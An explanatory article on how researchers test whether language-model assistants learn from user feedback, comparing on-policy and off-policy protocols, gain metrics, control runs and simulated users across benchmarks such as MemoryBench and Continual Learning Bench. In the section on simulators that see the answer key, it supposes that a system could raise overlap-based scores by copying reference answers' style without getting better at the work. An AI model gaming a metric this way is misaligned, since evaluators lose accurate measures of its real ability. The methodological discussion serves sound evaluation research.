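# Testing whether language-model assistants improve from user feedback: on-policy and off-policy protocols

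## The system, the feedback and the two ways of testing

A language-model assistant is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language, such as requests to draft a letter, explain a contract or write code. Its model gets its abilities from training before release, and in most products the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) then stay the same until the developer ships a new version. Users react to what the assistant produces. A customer may accept or reject a proposed solution, and an office worker may rewrite half a draft before sending it. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem observe in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that most deployed agents discard these reactions. An agent that works out a difficult request today therefore has to work it out again when the same request arrives tomorrow.

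A continual learning system keeps changing while in use and handles later requests better because of what happened on earlier ones. Researchers test for this in two ways. In an off-policy test, the system studies a fixed record of past answers and users' reactions to them. In an on-policy test, the system answers requests itself, gets reactions to those answers, updates, and moves on to further requests. The on-policy test is more like real service, but the off-policy test is easier to repeat. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all earlier benchmarks of conversational memory relied on off-policy testing.

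### What the system is and what it has to learn

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learning from user feedback, uses θ for the weights of a large language model (LLM) and M for whatever the LLM system stores outside those weights, such as documents, notes or a database of past conversations. The language model without M is the backbone. Given a request q, the system produces the response f(θ, M, q).

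Learning can happen in either part. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, changes θ. A retrieval system changes only M. It stores each past conversation, looks up the few that best match a new request, and gives them to the model together with that request. The answer can then change because the model reads different text. Tablan and colleagues tested another system of this kind, in which the agent writes down one rule after each task, in the form "when this happens, do that", and can search its stored rules during later tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accepts any combination of model and learning mechanism as a system. This is sensible for a test, because the tester only needs to send requests, read responses and pass on feedback.

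The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward, where it means a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For an assistant the situation is the request and the action is the response, so the policy is the way the system, in its present state, turns one into the other. Any update to θ or M makes a new policy. A system that has filed a single extra note may answer some request differently from now on, even though nobody has touched the model. (Usage varies a little. Cheng and colleagues treat the memory as an input to the policy: an observation and the current memory go in, a response and the next memory come out. The next response depends on the stored material under either description.)

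With these pieces Ai and colleagues can state the learning problem exactly. Requests arrive in order. At step t the user sends qₜ, the system answers, and the user reacts with the feedback s(qₜ, f(θₜ, Mₜ, qₜ)). Before that request the system has already collected a feedback log from the earlier steps:

Sₜ₋₁ = { s(qᵢ, f(θᵢ, Mᵢ, qᵢ)) : i = 1, …, t−1 }

The task is to use Sₜ₋₁ to find the θₜ and Mₜ that minimize the loss on the next request, l(qₜ, f(θₜ, Mₜ, qₜ)). The loss is a number that grows as the response gets worse.

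The system has to fix θₜ and Mₜ before it receives qₜ, so storing the right answer to an old request helps only if a similar request comes up again. Tests usually represent the next request with a held-out test set, a collection of requests on which the system never receives feedback.

The subscript i on θᵢ and Mᵢ means that each log entry records feedback on a response from the system as it was at step i. If the system updates after every request, then by step 500 it has feedback on 499 responses, each from a slightly different version of its own policy. An on-policy test uses the formula unchanged, though it usually updates the system in batches. An off-policy test replaces f(θᵢ, Mᵢ, qᵢ) with g(qᵢ), where g is the logging system, which produced the recorded responses. What the tested system learns does not affect g.

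### What users give back

Ai and colleagues sort feedback by whether the user meant to judge the response. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, either written criticism or a press of the "like" or "dislike" button. For example, a user might reply that a meeting summary leaves out the deadline, or press "dislike" on a recipe with the wrong quantities. Implicit feedback is a by-product of use, such as copying a draft email to the clipboard, closing the session after reading the answer, or opening a new session to ask the same question in other words.

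A system can learn much more from some of these signals than from others. Written criticism identifies the fault and often how to fix it, while a dislike shows only that something was wrong. Implicit acts are even harder to interpret, since a user who closes the window may have found the answer or given up. Ai and colleagues warn that such behaviour needs considerable analysis before it yields a reliable reward.

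Tablan and colleagues measured how much the richness of feedback matters. Their agent handled the same 97 simulated banking requests in four rounds, with a memory that began empty and stayed active throughout. In one condition, the agent learned after each task only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received, after a failure, the verified sequence of actions that would have solved the task. With the model Mistral Large, success-or-failure feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory, and adding corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Because the tasks repeated, a correction gave the agent the solution to a request it would see again, so the figures measure storing and reusing solutions more than doing better on new requests. All three researchers also work for The Memory Company and used their own memory product. The experiment is still a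 clean example of a live loop, because every piece of feedback concerned something the agent had just done.

### The two protocols

The off-policy protocol, in its stepwise form, runs as follows.

1. The logging system answers a set of training requests. Users react, or a user simulator does (a language model or program that plays the user), and the researchers store everything as a feedback log.
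2. The tested system receives one batch of the log and updates its weights or its memory.
3. The updated system answers the held-out test set, and the researchers record its score.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the log runs out.

A simpler version loads the whole log in one step and scores the system once. The stepwise version produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of feedback received.

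In the on-policy protocol the recording moves inside the loop.

1. The tested system, in its present state, answers a batch of training requests.
2. Users or a user simulator give feedback on those answers.
3. The system updates its weights or its memory from that feedback.
4. The updated system answers the held-out test set, and the researchers record its score.
5. The loop returns to step 1 with the updated system.

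Ai and colleagues implemented both protocols, with batches of 100 dialogues. Both protocols score the tested system on its own answers to the held-out requests, and they differ only in the material it learns from. If the log comes from the tested system in its initial state, and both protocols use the same requests, the first batch is the same in both apart from chance variation. Later batches differ once the system has learned something.

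### One complaint, followed through each loop

Suppose a user asks what notice period a rental contract requires. The assistant writes six paragraphs, and the user replies that the answer is too long.

In the off-policy protocol this exchange sits in the log, say in the fifth batch. By the time the tested system reaches it, similar complaints in the first four batches may already have taught it to answer the same question in two sentences, so the complaint is about a six-paragraph answer it would no longer write. The effect depends on how the system learns. A system that stores the complaint with the answer keeps the evidence that the answer was long, but one that stores only "answer more briefly" may cut further. After enough such entries it might leave out the date from which the notice runs, and the log contains no complaint that would correct this, because none of its answers was ever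 that short.

In the on-policy protocol, the fifth batch begins with the system using its current policy to answer the question in two sentences. The user has no reason to complain about length, so they ask what date the notice runs from. Because this feedback is about the current policy, the next update can act on it. Users can also report when the system has overcorrected.

The live loop makes it harder to tell why one system outperforms another. Two systems under test get different feedback because users are reacting to different answers. If one finishes ahead, it may have learned more from comparable feedback, or its answers may have drawn more useful reactions. With a fixed log, every system gets the same complaints, so a difference in the final scores has fewer possible causes. But an assistant in service influences the feedback it gets, for better or worse, and a fixed log doesn't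 measure that part of its performance.

Logs of longer conversations can include what happened after a complaint. In the dialogues that Ai and colleagues recorded, the simulated user and the assistant could talk for up to three turns, so an entry may also contain the logging system's attempt at a shorter answer and the user's reaction to it. The tested system then learns from a whole correction made by a different policy.

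### Another system's log and an outdated log of one's own

A log can be off-policy for two unrelated reasons. The responses may come from a different system, with its own faults and habits, or from the tested system itself before it updated. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train models further after the initial training, includes both a teacher model's outputs and "replayed traces from earlier policies" in its list of off-policy data.

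The difference between another system's log and an outdated log of the tested system's own matters when judging a test, because the mismatch develops differently. Another system's log can be a poor match from the first batch. If the logging system pads its answers and the tested system never did, complaints about padding are useless to the tested system and may do harm. An outdated log of the system's own fits well at first and less well as the system learns, so any damage should appear late in the learning curve. If the system learns nothing, its own log continues to fit. Collecting fresh answers from a different logging system does not fix the mismatch. Recording a fresh log with the updated system does remove the mismatch caused by learning, and a researcher who does so after every batch is running the on-policy protocol.

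Published tests include both kinds. Ai and colleagues collected their shared log from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, running without any memory. They mainly test the same model with various memories attached. Each of these systems starts out close to the model that produced the log, so the log is mostly of the outdated kind. For tasks that need stored background knowledge, they made a separate log for each system. When they moved to a larger backbone, Qwen3-32B, they reused the small model's log, so the larger model received criticism of mistakes it might not have made.

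Cheng and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy testing directly. In their off-policy arm, every system reads conversations that GPT-4.1 held with a simulated user, so every system except GPT-4.1 reads another model's log. A gap between the two arms therefore cannot show how much harm staleness does on its own. Also, their benchmark tests whether an assistant remembers changing facts about the user, such as plans and habits, which is a different skill from learning from criticism.

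### Three uses of the word

The literature uses "off-policy" in three senses. The one described so far refers to the source of the feedback that the researcher gives a learning system in a test.

A second sense concerns training. Zhao and colleagues define off-policy learning as updating a model on text that its current policy did not produce, such as expert demonstrations, and on-policy learning as updating it on its own fresh outputs and the feedback on them. They distinguish these terms from the older "offline" and "online", which in reinforcement learning usually separate training on a fixed dataset from training that keeps gathering new experience. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, classifies replaying old examples and imitating an older version of the model as off-policy, and argues that on-policy updates are better suited to preventing a model from forgetting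 what it could already do.

The type of training does not determine the type of test. A system in a live loop may collect new feedback every day but retrain each week on old dialogues, which is off-policy training within an on-policy test. A system may also use a fixed log to build a program that scores answers, then practise on new answers of its own, which is on-policy training within an off-policy test. Tablan and colleagues test their agent on-policy, although they do not train its weights. On-policy training does not require users, either. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a method in which a model rewards its own answers for agreeing with the majority of its other attempts.

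The remaining sense is statistical. Let π be a policy not yet in service and R(τ) the reward from a whole interaction τ. Off-policy evaluation, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, estimates J(π) = E[R(τ)], the average reward π would earn, from interactions that a different policy produced and without running π in the real environment. A plain average of the logged rewards would be badly biased, because the two policies produce different interactions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied the idea to logs from a health-coaching assistant in actual use, to compare ways of running it without a new trial on users. Cheng and colleagues also use the term "off-policy evaluation" for tests in which an assistant reads another's conversations and then answers questions itself.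 The quickest way to tell which is meant is to check whether the system changes during the study. In the statistical problem, π stays fixed throughout, and the aim is to estimate how good it already is.

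## Choosing tasks and controls so that a higher score means learning

An assistant's score can rise during a test without any learning if the later requests happen to be easier. The score can also be high throughout because the underlying model is strong. Both problems affect on-policy and off-policy tests, so a researcher has to deal with them before choosing a protocol, by picking requests on which experience can help and then running the same system without its experience for comparison.

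### Tasks that leave something to learn

Asawa and colleagues admit a task to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three conditions. (A task in their benchmark is a sequence of related problems that the system works through in order.)

Every system must start the task well below the best possible score so that it has room to improve. A high score must therefore depend on knowledge specific to the setting. If general training could supply that knowledge, a newer model might do as well on the first problem as an older one does after fifty, and a high score could reflect either prior ability or learning during the test.

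The problems must also share some structure that the system isn't told about but can work out from experience, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. Finally, earlier problems must give the system something to learn from, such as an error message or a failed test, and what it learns must still be useful a few problems later.

Most existing question sets fail these conditions because their designers wanted varied, independent questions. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) gave the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, where solving one problem does not necessarily help with the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with sequences deliberately designed so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused. The designed sequences distinguished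 memory designs more clearly than the ordinary ones, which did little to separate them. A flat learning curve on unrelated questions is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot learn.

With user feedback, the shared structure is often what the users want. For example, if an accounting firm has unwritten rules for letters to clients, an assistant can apply a correction on one letter to the next. But a correction to the date of a battle wouldn't help with a later question about tax.

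The benchmark's database task meets all three conditions. The system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews, with no description of how the database is organised. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers where the prices are and which units they use needs fewer queries on later questions.

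After question 20, Asawa and colleagues alter the database, as a company might when migrating to a new version. Among other changes, they add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one. A query on the old column still runs, but it returns outdated prices. The second half of the task thus also tests whether the system can discard knowledge that is no longer true. A deployed assistant faces the same problem when a user's preferences or a company's policies change.

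A researcher can also test whether a request depends on experience. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) ran an agent on each candidate request twice with the relevant messages from the user's history and twice without them. It kept the request only if the agent succeeded both times with the messages and failed both times without them. In one example, the user is out early and wants a latte, and only an earlier message reveals which café they go to at that hour. The test removes requests that are impossible and those that a competent model can handle without the history. Its results hold only for the model used, GPT-5.6-Luna, and a stronger model might guess some of the answers. *EvoMemBench* (2026), another benchmark of agent memory, has similar selection criteria and also requires verifiable outcomes.

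### Measuring gain

To separate learning from initial strength, Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways on the same problems. In the stateful run the system keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, which is the control, it starts every problem afresh. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty cancels out. The total gain is the sum over all the problems.

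Suppose two systems answer the same five database questions, and the last three are easier than the first two. System A has a strong model and System B a weaker one. Their rewards are as follows.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stateful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| A, stateless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| B, stateful | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
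| B, stateless | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

System A earns more in total, and its reward rises along the way. But its stateless reward rises identically, so its gain is zero. System B earns less but has a gain of 1.2, and by the fourth question it does as well as A. Someone who needs answers to only these five questions should still choose A, but B might overtake it over a longer period.

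Tasks have different reward scales, so Asawa and colleagues also divide the average gain by the headroom the system had without experience:

normalised gain = (r̄(stateful) − r̄(stateless)) / (r_max − r̄(stateless))

Here r̄ is the average reward per problem and r_max is the highest average possible. In the example, r_max is 1, and System B averages 0.56 with experience and 0.32 without. Its normalised gain is 0.24/0.68, or about 35% of the possible improvement.

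Dividing the gain by the headroom can mislead when the stateless score is close to the maximum. A system that averages 0.95 without experience has only 0.05 of headroom, so a chance difference of 0.01 between runs would look like a 20% gain. This is another reason to choose tasks with plenty of headroom.

### What Continual Learning Bench found

The benchmark covers six domains: software engineering, database querying, radio-spectrum monitoring, epidemiology, sales forecasting and poker. Two or three experts reviewed each task to judge whether it was realistic and whether experience should help. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems through each task five times, varying the order of the problems where possible, and averaged the results. They ran the stateless control once, because problem order cannot affect a system that remembers nothing.

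They tested leading models of spring 2026 with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest, full context, leaves the whole history in the prompt. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, a coding agent, condenses its conversation as it gets longer. The table gives seven of the twelve combinations. Normalised reward uses stateless GPT-5.4 as the zero point for every system, while normalised gain uses each system's own stateless run.

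| Method | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
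| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on both measures but captured only about a quarter of its headroom. ACE was the most expensive system and gained 8.6%. Its fairest comparison, full context with the same model (GPT-5.4), gained 20.1% at less than a third of the cost.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched full context on gain at the same cost when both used GPT-5.4. The length of the tasks, from 12 sales-forecasting problems to 120 poker hands, may also have favoured full context. Asawa acknowledged in the talk that the tasks may be too short to show the limits of keeping everything in the prompt.

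Of the two notepad systems, GPT-5.4 earned the higher reward, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more than twice the gain. Only the difference in gain is larger than the margin of error.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The leading system clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio-spectrum monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software engineering or epidemiology. In the database task, its stateless run often scored zero, so much of the gain came from avoiding outright failure.

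Asawa and colleagues split the gain at the points where a task switches to a new variant, such as a different poker opponent. The gain on the first problem after a switch, which they call stability, measures how well earlier knowledge carries over. The gain on the remaining problems, which they call plasticity, measures how well the system adapts to the new conditions. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, and nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

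The systems in this benchmark learn from their surroundings, for example from the result of a database query, a failed software test or an opponent's bets, and get no feedback from users. In the epidemiology task they do not even find out their score. A user's complaint can be vague or mistaken, so a method that learns well from query results may not learn well from complaints. Asawa sees personalisation to individual users as a future use of the method but doubts that current models can simulate users well enough to test it.

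### Making the control truly stateless

The gain is meaningful only if the stateless run starts afresh. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much packaged instructions help agents, sets out rules for this. Every run gets a new working folder and a new session, and shares no history, cache or memory with any other run. If the researchers cannot turn off the agent software's memory, they give the run an empty one. Afterwards they collect the results but pass nothing on to later runs. The rules also cover project notes that some agent software loads automatically, which are easy to overlook. If experience leaks into the control and helps it, the control's score rises and the researchers underestimate the gain.

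What a researcher needs to clear depends on the system. In the sales task of Continual Learning Bench, the agent can save code and trained forecasting models in its workspace, so deleting only its notes would leave much of its experience intact. If a system fine-tunes on feedback, the researcher needs to restore its original weights. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an external store gives the researcher more options: blocking writing, blocking reading or emptying the store. Comparing them can show whether a system fails to record useful lessons or records them but fails to use them.

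### What each control rules out

Even a correctly measured gain leaves open why experience helped. The survey recommends four controls, each of which removes a different rival explanation.

The no-memory control, or stateless run, measures what the model can already do, so comparing against it rules out a strong model or easier requests as the cause of a high score. Many memory systems do better than this control. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models, and every combination with a memory did better than the same software without one. However, the agent software also had a simple built-in memory, and adding another memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases compared with using the built-in memory alone.

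Some agents with an updating memory do no better than agents whose memory never changes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested code-repair agents that either kept one memory for all kinds of task or looked up lessons by kind of task. Over 27 task sequences, agents that looked up lessons by kind scored 0.063 higher on average than agents with a single memory, and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The single memory was therefore slightly worse than no updates, which comparing only the two memory designs would not have shown.

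The full-history control gives the model the entire record of past interactions. It rules out the possibility that a memory system does well only because its model reads more about the past. If the memory system still outperforms the control with the same amount of context, its way of selecting or organising the material probably helped. ACE did not outperform this control in Continual Learning Bench.

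A plain retrieval control comes in two versions. In one, it searches a fixed set of reference documents, which tests whether experience adds anything to good documentation. In the study by Tablan and colleagues, the agent without memory could search about 700 documents on the bank's policies, so the gains they report are beyond what document search alone achieved. In the other version, the control searches the raw record of past interactions, which tests whether summarising and reorganising that record, as many memory systems do, helps.

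*Memory Tax* (2026) uses retrieval from the raw record as its main baseline, and adjusts how many items each memory system retrieves so that the model receives a similar share of each store. At the same share, a system that compresses its history to a tenth of the original length gives the model a tenth as much text as retrieval from the raw record does. A researcher who matches either the share or the amount of text should therefore report both.

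The equal-compute control tests whether a gain comes from extra computation rather than memory. Memory systems often make extra model calls to write notes, search them or reflect on a mistake, and the same amount of computation might improve answers without any memory. Researchers can give the control an equal amount to use for, say, checking its answers. Continual Learning Bench reports costs but does not equalise them. This hardly matters for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but it would have mattered if an expensive system had won.

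These comparisons are cleaner in an off-policy test because the full-history control and the memory system learn from the same feedback log instead of each building its own history.

### Retrying, repeating and handling new requests

The conclusion also depends on which requests the researcher uses for scoring. Suppose a user tells an assistant that its summary of a rental contract leaves out the notice period.

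Suppose a user complains that a summary left out the notice period, and the assistant immediately tries again. If the second summary includes the notice period, this shows that the assistant can use feedback while the complaint is still in the conversation. That requires no lasting memory, so a successful retry is not evidence that the assistant's answers will be better next month.

Evaluators can also repeat the same request a week later, after the assistant has handled many others. Success then shows that the assistant kept what it learned about this contract, but it may have stored the finished summary, which would not help with any other contract.

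A new request, such as a summary of a different rental contract, tests whether the assistant learned something more general. An employment contract would be a harder test, because the assistant would have to recognise that notice periods matter there too. The survey distinguishes these two levels of transfer, one within a familiar kind of task and the other to a different kind that shares some structure with it. For both tests, the researcher has to keep near-copies of training requests out of the held-out set. Otherwise the assistant can reuse an old answer and appear to have generalised.

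*CLIN* (2023), an early study of a language agent that learns through memory, shows why gains from earlier experience should be kept separate from gains from continued learning. The agent carried out experiments in a simulated science environment. When it moved to a new environment, earlier experience raised its initial score by 4 points, and continued learning there added another 17. On new tasks, earlier experience added 13 points and continued learning added 7. Earlier experience therefore accounted for most of the gain on new tasks but only a small part of it in new environments.

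Tablan and colleagues measured improvement on repeated attempts at the same tasks. Each agent attempted all 97 banking tasks once before repeating any, so many other tasks came between two attempts at the same one. This order also allows a rough check for transfer. By the time an agent with memory reached the last tasks in the first round, its memory already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped with new tasks, first-round results should have been better with memory than without. The agent without memory solved 6 tasks in that round, compared with 5 for the agent that learned only whether it had succeeded and 9 for the one that also received corrections. The researchers treat these figures as statistically indistinguishable.

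Tablan and colleagues argue that their system's memory holds rules about situations, not just answers, and that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time. They also found that a second model did better when it read the rules the first had written. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers could have helped it too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen kinds of task, and say they intend the memory for recurring situations. For a help desk that handles the same few problems every week, a gain on repeated requests may be most of what matters.

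In Continual Learning Bench, each problem normally appears once per run, so the gain measures improvement on new problems in a familiar setting. Such gains are harder to achieve than gains on repeated problems. Shu and colleagues found that memory often brought only limited gains on held-out tasks and sometimes made performance worse.

### Separating improvement, transfer and forgetting

A single final score cannot show whether a system learned slowly or learned quickly and then forgot. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, whose five test modes together measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the handling of conflicting knowledge. The benchmark includes coding, web tasks and long conversations, and can mix different kinds of task in one sequence, as happens in real work.

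A researcher has to test the same abilities more than once to tell these outcomes apart. The survey recommends measuring each ability before the system learns it, right after, and again after later updates. In the following invented example, an assistant gets feedback on letters and then on invoices, but never on reports. Its stateless control scores 0.4 on all three in every round of testing.

| | Letters | Invoices | Reports | Average |
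|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| After feedback on letters | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| After feedback on invoices | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The average rises at every step, even though the assistant loses most of what it learned about letters. The first rise in the letters column is improvement, and the later fall is forgetting. The small rise for reports is transfer, since the assistant never received feedback on reports.

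The survey measures retention as the gain that remains divided by the gain immediately after learning. For letters, the gain was 0.4 at first and 0.1 at the end, so the assistant retained 25%. The ratio is meaningful only if there was an initial gain. To test for conflicting knowledge, the researcher also checks whether the assistant adopts new rules when the firm changes its rules for letters, and whether it still follows those that have not changed.

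Forgetting can happen even when an old note remains in the store, because newer notes can push it down the search results until the system no longer retrieves it. A researcher who only checks that the note still exists will miss this, so the test has to measure the answers.

Tablan and colleagues measured retention by how often an agent that solved a task in one round solved it again in the next. The benchmark's usual reliability score couldn't measure this because it counts only tasks solved in all four rounds, which excludes any task that the agent fails once and then masters. With Mistral Large, all three conditions scored 3.1% on it. On the retention measure, the agent that was told only whether it had succeeded solved a task again 88% of the time. The agent that received corrections solved twice as many tasks at least once (32 compared with 16), but it repeated its successes only 65%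 of the time.

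## Where the feedback comes from: simulated users and recorded users

Testing whether an assistant learns from users requires thousands of reactions, and recruiting people is slow and expensive. Ai and colleagues use a language model as the user instead. A simulated user can react to any answer, including one the system could not have given before its latest update, so researchers can run an on-policy test without recruiting anyone. Recorded conversations contain the reactions of real people, but only to the answers those people received.

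### How a simulated user reacts

Ai and colleagues generate feedback in two ways, depending on whether a program can check the answer. Two of their datasets, Locomo and DialSim, contain factual questions about long conversations and television scripts. For these, a program compares the response with the correct answer and sets a satisfaction score from 1 to 10. On DialSim, a correct answer scores 9 and a wrong one scores 3. Fixed templates then turn the score into the simulated user's reply.

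For open-ended work such as writing, the model Qwen3-32B plays the user. Its prompt describes a persona, a level of expertise and the criteria for a good answer, and often includes a reference answer. In a science-news dataset, the model plays a journalist or editor who asked for an article explaining a research paper to general readers, and it sees the title and abstract of an existing popular article on that paper. It first assesses the assistant's response in writing, then decides whether to continue the conversation and, if so, writes the user's next message.

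A separate prompt asks a model to score the response from 1 to 10, again with the reference in view. Two curves turn this score S into the probability that the user presses a button:

P(like | S) = c_L / (1 + e^(−1.5(S − 7.5)))

P(dislike | S) = c_D / (1 + e^(1.5(S − 4.5)))

The constants c_L and c_D set the overall rates of likes and dislikes. Ai and colleagues chose them so that 6.5% of responses get a like or a dislike, and 86% of those are likes. They took both figures from earlier studies of deployed chatbots. On tasks with long answers, simulated users also copy a response four times as often as they like one. The table gives part of the result.

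| Score | Share of responses | Chance of a like | Chance of a dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.01% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 17.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 41.1% | 7.7% | 0.02% |

A bad response is more likely to get a dislike than a good one is to get a like. Likes still outnumber dislikes, because about 91% of responses score 7 or higher.

### Feedback that looks human

To check the simulated written feedback, Ai and colleagues sampled 200 tasks and hired professional annotators to write feedback on each. Nine other people, mostly students, then compared the human and simulated versions, with three judging each task. They preferred the simulated feedback overall by 59.0% to 41.0%, and for relevance by 59.5% to 40.5%. The two tied on naturalness.

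The judges often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.09 for naturalness, 0.27 for overall quality and 0.38 for relevance. Ai and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the simulated feedback from human feedback. However, the human feedback came from paid writers working from the task's requirements and evaluation criteria. A user who wanted the letter or the summary for their own purposes might have written something much shorter and vaguer. The judges' preference for the simulated feedback on relevance could also be a concern, if it means that the simulator gives more useful guidance than people do.

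Comparing single messages also cannot show whether simulated feedback as a whole resembles real feedback. A learning system is affected by which faults attract complaints, how often, and in how much detail. Suppose a simulator reads 100 reports and politely asks for sources every time, while only five real users in 100 would have mentioned them. Each simulated message could pass as human, but the system would learn that users care most about sources. Judges who see one message at a time could not notice this. Detecting it requires comparing how often real and simulated users make each kind of complaint.

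### Answering the same request again

Ai and colleagues also tested whether the feedback is useful. Qwen3-8B answered a request, talked with the simulated user for up to three turns, then read the whole dialogue and answered the original request again. On 422 creative requests from WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, the average score rose from 5.35 to 6.74 out of 10.

Results also improved on most other datasets, though not on every measure. The second versions of the science-news articles were closer to the reference articles but harder to read on all three readability indices. The test had no control in which the user says only "please try again". The model could see its earlier attempts when it wrote the final answer, so some of the improvement may have come from redrafting.

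The size of the effect is also doubtful. In the main experiments, the same model answered held-out requests from the same datasets with no memory or feedback. Those scores should be similar to the scores of its first answers in the retry test, but on several datasets they are much higher.

| Dataset | Retry test, first answer | Retry test, after feedback | Held-out requests, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
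| WritingBench, creative | 5.35 | 6.74 | 6.69 |
| WritingBench, academic | 5.41 | 6.75 | 6.91 |
| WritingBench, politics and law | 5.94 | 6.78 | 7.07 |
| HelloBench, creative (out of 1) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy of 1.34. Scores on the held-out creative requests have a standard deviation of 1.27, so even with only 50 requests their average would have a standard error of about 0.18. A difference in how the researchers generated or scored the answers seems more likely. The retry test is reasonable evidence that the feedback contains usable information, but if 6.69 is the right starting point, the improvement on creative writing nearly disappears.

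### When the simulator has the answer key

A simulator that has seen the reference answer can reveal part of it. In one dataset used by Ai and colleagues, the task is to write a court judgment from the facts of a case, and the reference is the real judgment. An ordinary user might complain only that the reasoning is thin, while a simulator with the judgment in its prompt might reply that the sentence should be 18 months and that a different article of the law applies. The system would then store part of the answer as user feedback. The general prompt templates that the researchers published do not tell the simulator to withhold the reference.

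The damage from leaked answers depends on which requests the researcher uses for scoring. A leaked answer helps directly in a retry test. It helps less with new requests, since a different defendant gets a different sentence. But the system can also learn from leaked material what reference answers look like, including their length and usual phrases. In several of the datasets, a response is scored by its overlap with the reference text, so a system could raise its score by copying the references' style without getting better at the work.

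One result suggests that leakage did not help much. Ai and colleagues loaded the feedback dialogues into five memory systems and gave them the same training requests again, in three subject areas. If the dialogues had contained many usable answers, scores should have risen sharply. Only 6 of the 15 combinations of system and subject area did better than the model without memory, and the largest improvement was about 0.01 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Either the feedback leaked little, or the systems failed to find and use what it leaked. If the second explanation is right, leakage will matter more as memory systems improve.

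The researchers also replaced Qwen3-32B with a model from another developer, Mistral3.2-24B, as the simulated user for legal tasks. Only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped places in the ranking. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one model's behaviour. The replacement does not address leakage, because both models had the same references.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user and the evaluator different information. In its 806 tasks, which cover areas such as health, coding and travel, the simulated user gets a persona and the facts that person would know, such as a patient's background and symptoms. Only the evaluator gets the reference answers, hidden software tests and scoring rubrics. The benchmark compares assistants and doesn't test learning, but a learning test could use the same separation.

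Without the answer key, the simulator will miss some real errors and complain about some correct answers. Real users do this too, though not necessarily about the same answers. Some real users do know the right answer, such as a lawyer correcting a junior colleague's draft, and for them detailed corrections are realistic. Tablan and colleagues reported results with and without verified corrections separately, so readers can choose the condition closer to their own users. A researcher who needs the answer key for accuracy can rerun part of the test without it and compare the gains, or search the feedback for facts that appear in the answer key but in neither the request nor the response.

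### Likes with errors in them

Real users sometimes like a poor answer or ignore a good one. Ai and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on legal tasks, using only likes as feedback. In one experiment, they varied how demanding the simulated users were by moving the midpoint of the like curve between 3 and 9. The performance of two plain retrieval systems changed little, and was somewhat better with demanding users. A-Mem, a memory system that links related notes, performed best with a midpoint of 6.5 and much worse when users became very selective. Demanding users give a system fewer but better examples, and A-Mem seems to need more examples than they provide.

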